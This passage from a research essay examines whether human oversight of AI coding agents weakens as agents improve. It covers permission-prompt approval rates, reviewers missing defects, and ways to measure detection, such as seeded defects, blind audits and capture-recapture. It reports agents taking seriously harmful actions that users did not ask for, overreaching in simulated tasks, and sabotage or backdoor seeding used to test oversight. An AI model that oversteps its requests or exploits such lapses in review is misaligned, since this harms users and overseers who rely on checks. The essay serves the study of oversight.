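Data from real sessions also suggest that people approve harmful actions. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions in manual mode, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different work. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions, so they don't measure how often users let harm through in general.

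### When bad actions are common

People refused actions far more often in an experiment where bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

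The contrast with 13.6% does not measure the effect of reliability, because Yan's participants were different people doing a different task, with short plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands. The actions were also less clearly wrong. Most participants (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which some may have found helpful, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

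Comparing two groups in Yan's study is more informative. For another 44 participants, an AI model automatically approved eight of the routine actions, leaving ten for the participant to review, including all seven that went too far. Seven of their ten prompts were therefore bad, compared with seven of 18 in the first group. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8 but blocked slightly fewer of the bad actions (53.9%), though the difference in blocking could easily be chance.

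The second group spent longer on each prompt but caught no more bad actions. If people miss bad actions mainly because they are rare, this group should have done better. However, the prompts they saw were probably harder to decide, and they may have assumed that the AI model had already dealt with anything dangerous. Bad actions were also far from rare even in the first group, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that goes wrong once in a thousand actions.

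Letting people set rules in advance did not help either. Yan asked 35 participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the bad actions that the assistant asked them about.

### What approval rates leave out

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company says this suggests many people click without reading. But if 97% of the commands are what the user wants, someone who reads each one carefully will also approve 97%. Inferring inattention from the rate requires knowing what share of commands users should refuse.

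Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which shows that they don't approve everything automatically. But a plan sets out the whole approach, so it contains more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for changes. Users could therefore reject far more plans than commands even if they reviewed both equally carefully.

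The March article gave an approval rate of 93%. The two figures may not measure the same thing, although they seem to show that refusals fell from 7% to 3% in less than five months. Anthropic gave no time period, sample or definition for the 93%. The group of users who still saw prompts had also changed, because anyone who had switched to auto mode since March no longer answered most of them.

Approval rates also omit commands that never produce a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. A developer who turns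 prompts off reduces scrutiny much more than one who reads them hastily, but their commands no longer count toward the approval rate.

Perhaps only a few actions need close attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API, the service that other companies build on, are irreversible. Approving the rest quickly may be sensible, as long as users notice the irreversible ones. The 13.6% result is worrying because the testers mostly failed to notice a clearly dangerous command.

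### Experienced users let the agent run, and interrupt it more

The same study found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

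Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This could be a better use of their attention, because someone who watches the agent's overall direction may notice a misunderstanding that isn't visible in any single command.

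The data also fit a decline in oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

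A turn can also contain more work when the user is more experienced. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each instruction led to about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced Claude Code users differ by as much, interruptions fell with experience from about one per 100 actions to one per 133, even though they rose per turn. This comparison is rough because expertise in a task differs from experience with Claude Code.

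Users also stop the agent when they reject an approval prompt. If an average turn produces three prompts and a user rejects 3% of them, rejections alone stop the agent in about 9% of turns. A user who switches to automatic approval can no longer make those rejections, and an increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would not make up for them. This would not apply if Anthropic already counts a rejection as an interruption.

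Interrupting an agent also comes too late for some mistakes. A user who watches an agent delete the wrong database can stop it from doing anything else, but a permission prompt would have given the user a chance to prevent the deletion.

### The users who stayed

These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, not the same users over time. The new users include people who will stop using the tool because they don't like it, and those people never reach a 750th session. The comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so those who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day and are unlikely to be typical.

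Suppose, for example, that two thirds of new users are cautious and let the agent run without approval in 10% of their sessions, while the other third do so in 40%. The average for new users is 20%. If all the cautious users gradually stop using the tool, the average rises to 40%, even though the remaining users behave as before. Anthropic reads the gradual rise in its data as a sign that trust builds slowly, but the average would also rise gradually if cautious users left over time.

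Product settings and tasks may also have contributed. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to discover the alternative. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which call for more interruptions. The work also changed between October 2025 and April 2026, as the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% and more people used the agent to run software, analyse data and write documents.

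By the time users reached high session counts, better models were available. Automatic approval could therefore have increased because users gained experience, because the agent made fewer mistakes, or both. Comparing people who were new in October with people who were new in January would help separate these causes.

Users do not seem to have responded immediately to better models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, with no jump when a new model came out. If people had quickly given each new model as much freedom as its reliability justified, turn lengths would probably have jumped. But this measure covers only the longest one in a thousand turns, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

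People were also less involved where mistakes were probably more likely. Anthropic estimates that on the public API, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. This is probably because approving each step becomes tedious when a task has hundreds of them. Reliability cannot easily explain the difference, unless people give complex tasks mainly to agents they have already tested.

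### Fewer interventions as success rates rose

Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to linking oversight with reliability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

We can't tell from this 39% fall in interventions whether staff were paying less attention, because we don't know whether mistakes fell by less than that. The success rate doubled, but how far failures fell depends on where it started. If success rose from 20% to 40%, failures fell by a quarter, and staff intervened less often per failure. If it rose from 40% to 80%, failures fell by two thirds, and staff intervened more often per failure.

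The two measures also cover different work, since the success rate is for the hardest tasks and the number of interventions is averaged over sessions. A failed session can contain one mistake or many. As with Anthropic's later figures, Claude judged whether each session succeeded.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about both reviewing code and approving agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance, and the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

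Approving some actions without close review can be reasonable, and the survey counted anyone who often did this for at least one of seven kinds of action. But some of those kinds were risky. Among respondents, 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely, and 36% did the same for requests to use the internet or an outside service.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they still received, and were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. Among respondents who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to be due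 only to heavy users hearing about more problems and approving more prompts.

Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and requests for sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that the changed lines give people something concrete to check.

When Salerno and colleagues asked about changes over time, 34% of their 107 respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests. Familiarity was only part of the explanation. The people they interviewed also mentioned the number of requests, and some relied on a restricted environment to limit the damage. However, about 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected.

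*Looks Fine to Me* links reduced checking more directly to reliability. One interviewee checked the AI's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. But interviewees also gave other reasons for checking less.

Self-reports probably overstate how careful people are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The groups and settings differed, but people also misjudge their own attention. *Looks Fine to Me* describes an experiment in which 36 people readily noticed faulty code when a check failed visibly but often missed faults that caused no visible failure, even though they felt confident. A dangerous command awaiting approval has not run yet, so there is no visible failure to warn the user.

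## Measurements that would settle the question

To know whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, researchers have to count the errors reviewers miss. Ordinary records leave out most of these, because a missed error is recorded only if it causes trouble and somebody reports it.

### Too few defects to count

1,000 changes contain about ten defects at an error rate of 1%. If reviewers catch six of them, their estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 88%, so they might be missing most defects or very few.

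Comparing two periods or two agents takes far more data. To tell a detection probability of 60% from one of 50%, a study needs about 390 defects in each group. (This assumes the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real difference.) The number of changes that contain 390 defects depends on the agent:

| Error rate | Changes needed in each group |
|---|---|
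| 10% | 3,900 |
| 1% | 39,000 |
| 0.1% | 390,000 |

Someone who reviews ten changes a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 15 years to review 39,000 changes. The company that He et al. studied produced 196,212 pull requests in 28 months. At an error rate of 0.1%, these would contain about 196 defects, half the number needed for a single group.

A sudden collapse in review quality would be easier to measure than a gradual decline. If reviewers went from catching 90% of defects to catching 40%, a study could usually detect the drop with around 15 defects in each group. If 1% of changes contained a defect, that would take about 1,500 changes per group. Someone would still have to find the defects that the reviewers missed.

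### Planting known errors

One solution is for a colleague or a program to add a known defect to a change before it reaches the reviewer. The detection probability is then the share of these planted defects that reviewers report. The number of defects no longer depends on how good the agent is, so 390 planted defects per group are enough at any error rate. Anthropic's test of permission prompts used this method, showing each of 1,053 testers one dangerous command.

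At many airports, software now routinely inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, which is called threat image projection. If the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. The screener then has to examine the bag again without the projected image. The idea is older than airport security screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

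*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The target was to project an item into 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that the system monitored them. The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones. Overall, though, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Scores on seeded threats can therefore show who is better, or whether performance is changing, but they overstate how many real threats people catch.

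Scoring individuals reliably takes many tests. Statistical reliability runs from 0, for a score that is pure chance, to 1, for a score with no measurement error. At the airport, screeners needed an average of 125 projected items each to reach a reliability of 0.7, and 214 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum for scores that affect someone's job. At the airport's rate, a code reviewer who reads ten changes a day would see only about 72 seeded defects a year. A company could therefore hardly score reviewers individually, but six reviewers together would see more than 390 a year. That is enough for a rough estimate of the team's detection rate, but a precise estimate needs more reviewers because some are consistently better than others.

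The airport's scores also rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large and representative library of items. A test of code reviewers would likewise need a steady supply of new defects.

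### How seeding distorts what it measures

Seeding increases the number of errors that reviewers meet. If a team plants a defect in 2.9% of changes, chosen at random, this is what happens:

| Agent's own error rate | Changes with at least one defect after seeding |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% |

The best agent in the table makes a hundredth as many errors as the worst, but with seeded defects included, its reviewers still see about a quarter as many. The seeded defects may keep those reviewers alert, and the team would then conclude that better agents don't make people less careful. Airports want this effect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that they project fake threats into X-ray images partly to make threats less rare and to give screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide.

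A team could plant defects in only 0.1% of changes. For an agent that makes errors in 1% of its changes, this would increase the number of errors by just a tenth, but the team would again need 390,000 changes to collect 390 planted defects. Testing many people once each, as Anthropic did, would work better because nobody would have time to adjust to the extra errors.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. At airports, some projected items look artificial, for example because a bomb lies at a different angle from everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a test in which 83 screeners searched 600 images from an airport's system. About one image in six had this kind of flaw, and screeners found those threats more easily. The effect on the overall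 score was small. Without the flaws, screeners at that airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

The difference can be much larger for code, at least for AI reviewers. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), Kumar, Bararia and Raj used a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of defects found with the share of reports that were correct. The score was 0.847 on synthetic defects and 0.066 on real pull requests. Reports of real problems that nobody had recorded would count as mistakes, which may explain part of the drop.

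The choice of defects can determine the result. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used five short functions, each with one planted bug. In one experiment, AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bugs required. Any programmer can spot a loop that stops one step early, but noticing that a premium should depend on the actual number of days in the year requires knowing the insurance industry's conventions.

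Real bugs from a project's own history are probably the best source of seeds. Yang and colleagues collected such bugs to test AI reviewers. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review, but only 64.2% of those that people had missed. So a team that seeds only the kinds of bug its reviewers have caught before will probably overestimate their detection rate. To measure a trend, the team should also keep the difficulty of the seeded bugs constant and count false alarms on sound changes, since reviewers can raise their detection rate just by flagging more.

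### Consent and safeguards

Planting errors in other people's work without their agreement can do harm. In August 2020, researchers from the University of Minnesota used false identities to send deliberately faulty patches to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They called the patches "hypocrite commits" and wrote a paper about them. The date comes from a report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, quoted in Machek (2021).

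The dispute became public in April 2021. Kernel developers then rechecked the University of Minnesota's earlier contributions, and the researchers withdrew their paper. The Linux Technical Advisory Board found that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. But the experiment had taken up volunteers' time and damaged their trust. The university apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

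In a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the researchers who had complained to the conference due to publish the paper argued that it is unethical for an experiment without consent to cause any harm, including wasted time. LWN reports that the board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers.

Companies can avoid most of these problems. They can tell reviewers that some changes will contain planted defects, without saying which or when, and let people decline to take part. Software should block any change with a planted defect from being merged, so that safety doesn't depend on somebody remembering to remove it. A company can wait until the end of a study to tell reviewers what they missed, but it should remove the defects immediately. It should also keep the results out of performance reviews, or people will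 spend their time hunting for planted errors and neglect the other purposes of code review.

Asking reviewers for consent can bias the measurement, because people who expect planted defects probably look harder than they normally would. One compromise is to withhold what the test measures, as Anthropic did.

### Checking a random sample again

The most direct way to find missed defects is to give skilled auditors plenty of time to recheck a random sample of the changes that passed review. The auditors don't know who reviewed each change or, if possible, whether an agent wrote it. The share of sampled changes in which they find a defect is an estimate of the escape rate. Unlike seeding, this method measures natural errors and doesn't interfere with the reviewers' work.

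Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 changes, of which 100 contain a defect, and catch 60 of the 100. Auditors then recheck 1,000 of the 9,940 changes that passed and find four defects. Scaling up from this sample gives an estimate of about 40 escaped defects and a detection probability of 60%. But with only four defects in the sample, the number of escapes could plausibly be between 11 and 102, and the detection probability between 37% and 85%. If each recheck takes half an hour, the team spends 500 hours to get this imprecise estimate.

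Auditors also miss defects. If they find only 70% of those in the sample, the estimated number of escapes falls from 40 to 28, and the reviewers' detection probability appears to be 68%. Lijo recommends blind audits for comparing work done with and without AI, and notes that if an audit misses the same share of defects in both groups, it can shrink the apparent difference but not create one. An audit can create a false difference if it finds some kinds of defect more reliably than others. For example, if security flaws make up a growing share of an agent's remaining errors, and auditors overlook them as reviewers do, the escape rate could appear to fall when it hasn't.

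### Two independent reviewers

Two people who review the same changes separately can estimate how many defects both of them missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, researchers catch, mark and release some, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose Ana finds 30 defects in a set of changes and Ben finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. Ben found 18 of Ana's 30, or 60%. If Ana's defects are typical, Ben probably found about 60% of all the defects, so there are about 24 / 0.6 = 40. In general,

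estimated total = (found by Ana × found by Ben) / found by both

Ana and Ben found 36 different defects between them, so about four of the estimated 40 remain. Ana's detection probability is 18/24, or 75%, and Ben's is 60%. At an error rate of 1%, they would each have to read about 4,000 changes to come across 40 defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compares six versions of the method in simulations and recommends one with a small correction for low numbers, which gives an estimate of 39.8 defects here. It also cites a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average, so Ben's 60% would not be unusual.

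The formula assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on real inspections of requirements documents and found that no version was accurate with fewer than four inspectors and that the estimates were generally too low.

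For the question of decay, this bias is worse than it sounds. Suppose each reviewer finds 80% of obvious defects and 10% of subtle ones, and a new agent makes half as many obvious errors as the old one but just as many subtle ones:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious defects | 40 | 20 |
| Subtle defects | 20 | 20 |
| Found by each reviewer | 34 | 18 |
| Found by both | 25.8 | 13 |
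| Estimated detection probability | 76% | 72% |
| True detection probability | 57% | 45% |

Detection falls by 12 points, but the method measures a fall of only 4. A team can reduce this error by estimating each kind of defect separately, if it finds enough of each. It must also keep the two reviewers from seeing each other's comments, which pull requests normally display. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) adapts the approach to estimate a defect rate across many items, which a team reviewing a stream of changes would want. It also compares the approach with a method that doesn't require knowing which defects both inspectors found.

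An AI reviewer could serve as the second inspector at little cost. Capture-recapture assumes that the AI's misses are unrelated to people's, but the figures from Yang and colleagues suggest that they are partly related, since Opus 5 did better on bugs that people had caught. The error may still be tolerable. If people actually caught 50% of the bugs, those figures imply that capture-recapture would estimate 55%. But the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so the error could be larger for bugs that stay hidden. People would also have to confirm that the problems the AI reported were real.

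### Tracing failures back to the review

A team can wait for missed defects to cause trouble and then trace them back to the reviews that missed them. When somebody fixes a bug, the version history shows who last changed the faulty lines and in which pull request. The team can then look up who reviewed that pull request, how long they spent on it, which version of the agent wrote it, and how many agent-written changes the reviewer had already seen. This method takes little effort and uses real errors, especially ones that mattered to somebody.

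But the link from a bug to its origin is often wrong. If a developer tidied up a faulty line without changing what it did, the bug may be traced to the tidying. Yang and colleagues took 1,168 of the links that looked strongest, had an AI model check whether each linked change had really introduced the bug, and kept 736. Tracing also works poorly for omissions, such as a missing permission check, because the fix may only add lines, leaving no faulty line to trace.

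Results can depend on the method. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* traced bugs in this way and found that agents' pull requests introduced them less often than human ones did. The difference held in every quarter of a project's agent use but was statistically significant only in the fourth. The paper suggests that reviewers may get better, not worse, at handling AI-written code with experience. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues instead looked for follow-up fixes within 30 days and found that agents' changes needed them more often than human ones. Neither study connects its results to how closely anyone had read the code.

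Comparisons over time also need equal follow-up periods. A change from last month has had less time to fail than one from last year, so a simple count of failures will make recent reviews look better. A team could count only failures within 90 days of each merge, but this would miss security flaws that take years to surface.

### A study that would separate the explanations

None of these methods alone would show why detection fell. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue, reliance on automation and ability to judge when to trust it. Such a study should separately randomise how often the agent is wrong and what reviewers are told about it. Lijo's experiment varied both for AI reviewers, but nobody appears to have done this with people reviewing code.

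Researchers can't set an agent's error rate directly, and comparing a weak model with a strong one would change the kinds of error as well as the rate. They could instead take code changes that auditors have checked thoroughly and add real past bugs to a chosen share of them. Seeding bugs would not distort the result here, because the error rate is what the study sets out to vary. The researchers should draw the bugs for every error rate from the same pool, so that those used at low rates are not inherently harder to find.

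Suppose half the reviewers get changes of which 8% are faulty, and the other half get changes of which 2% are. Within each half, the researchers tell some reviewers that the rate is 8% and others that it is 2%. With the example costs used earlier, where checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%, Lijo's model predicts:

| | Told 8% | Told 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defects missed, at either true rate | 11% | 42% |
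| Escapes per 1,000 changes if the true rate is 8% | 8.5 | 34 |
| Escapes per 1,000 changes if the true rate is 2% | 2.1 | 8.5 |

In the model, the share of defects missed depends only on what share of changes reviewers believe is faulty. If reviewers who were told the same fault rate miss a larger share of defects when faults are actually rarer, the cause must be something other than what they were told, such as the prevalence effect or a belief they formed from experience. To help tell these explanations apart, the researchers should ask reviewers every month what share of changes they think is faulty. They should also tell one group nothing about the fault rate, to see whether those reviewers come to trust the agent too much.

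Every reviewer should get the same number of changes per day, of similar length, apart from one extra group with twice as many. The study should follow the same people for months and record the minutes they spend actively reading, the defects they catch at each level of severity, their false alarms, and the defects that escape. A test without time pressure at the beginning and end would show whether they had lost skill. The main explanations predict different results:

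| Explanation | When reviewers miss more | Active reading time | Distinguishing sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | When told, correctly, that errors are rarer | Shorter | Escapes per 1,000 changes stay level or fall |
| Over-trust | When they believe that errors are rarer than they are | Shorter | Escapes rise, and reviewers' own estimates of the error rate are too low |
| Habituation | After many reviews, whatever the error rate | Shorter as months pass | Reviewers' estimates stay accurate while their attention falls |
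| Workload | When they have more changes to review | Shorter in the group with extra work | Detection recovers when the extra work stops |
| Prevalence effect | When they meet fewer errors, whatever they believe | Similar or somewhat shorter | Fewer false alarms, and misses even in lines they have read |

Several of these could be true at once, and the study would estimate how much each contributes. Telling some reviewers a false error rate deceives them, so participants would have to agree in advance that some information might be wrong, and learn the truth afterwards.

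The study would be expensive but possible. Someone who reviews ten changes a day for 100 working days would encounter about 20 defects at the 2% rate. To find a 20-point difference in detection, each group needs about 100 defects, or five reviewers. Ten per group would be safer because reviewers differ in skill. The four main groups would then read 40,000 changes, which would take over 13,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Finding a 10-point difference would take about four times as many reviewers.

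This design can't test agents with an error rate of 0.1%, because each reviewer would see only about one defect in the whole study. For agents that reliable, researchers could show many people a random number of correct changes each, followed by a single seeded defect.

An experiment could settle whether repetition or trust in the agent explains the decline in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. After 40 harmless prompts, the researchers could tell half the testers that a less reliable agent had taken over, without changing how the prompts looked. If those testers caught many more dangerous commands than the rest, trust would explain much of the decline. If they did no better, repetition would be the more likely cause.

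### What companies could record now

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less demanding measurement, called oversight effectiveness retrospectives, for companies that use AI to develop AI. A company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as pull requests, and record whether and how people reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects it contained, how severe they were, and when someone discovered them. It would then report the share of work with defects and the time until discovery for each level of severity.

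The time of discovery is the most useful part, because it shows what share of the known defects review caught. If a company finds 60 defects in review, 15 more before release and five afterwards, review caught 75% of them. The true share is lower, since some defects are still undiscovered. Chan and colleagues interpret more frequent defects as a sign that oversight is falling short. But a company that starts checking more thoroughly will also find more defects, so a retrospective can show a trend only if the amount of rechecking stays constant. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may define defects and reviews differently, and that existing checks may be better at finding human errors than AI ones.

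Chan and colleagues also propose a form of seeding, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or plant backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in a test environment and measures how often its oversight catches this. They suggest recording scrutiny with software that classifies what is on researchers' screens and tracks, among other things, how long they spend reviewing AI's work. They consider this moderately feasible, with privacy the main obstacle, and note that people may think harder in less time.

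Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which instead test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted work understand it. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it without telling the team, and then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that they understand it.

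An audit of how well developers understand their code does not directly measure how well they find defects in it. A developer can explain a program's design perfectly and still overlook an integer overflow that an outsider who knows little about the program may spot at once. An audit also covers a whole piece of work, which may include hundreds of pull requests, so it cannot show which defects a reviewer caught. But people who no longer understand their own code will probably struggle to find its subtler errors. A company could test this by checking whether teams with better audit results also catch more seeded defects.

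The audits are designed to reveal widespread failure, not to measure small changes. If teams fail 10% of the time, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. But one failure in 22 is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.1% to 23%, so a company could not tell from a few dozen audits whether understanding was declining. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a first trial of this size, which nobody has yet run, would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They also warn that if the trial found no problems, it could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

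In this evidence, only airports appear to measure detection routinely by seeding. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold. In software, Anthropic has published one seeding experiment on permission prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI both report how often staff intervene in agents' work, but Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what the agents produce.

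Yang and colleagues come close to a regular test for code. They built 800 review tasks from past bugs in one large company's private code, and they advise other teams to build tasks from their own code. They tested AI reviewers on these tasks, but a company could give the same tasks to people. No company appears to publish the share of seeded or independently audited defects that its human reviewers catch in agents' code. Companies have a reason to keep such results private. Chan and colleagues rate data from retrospectives as moderately to highly sensitive because the data could expose weak oversight.
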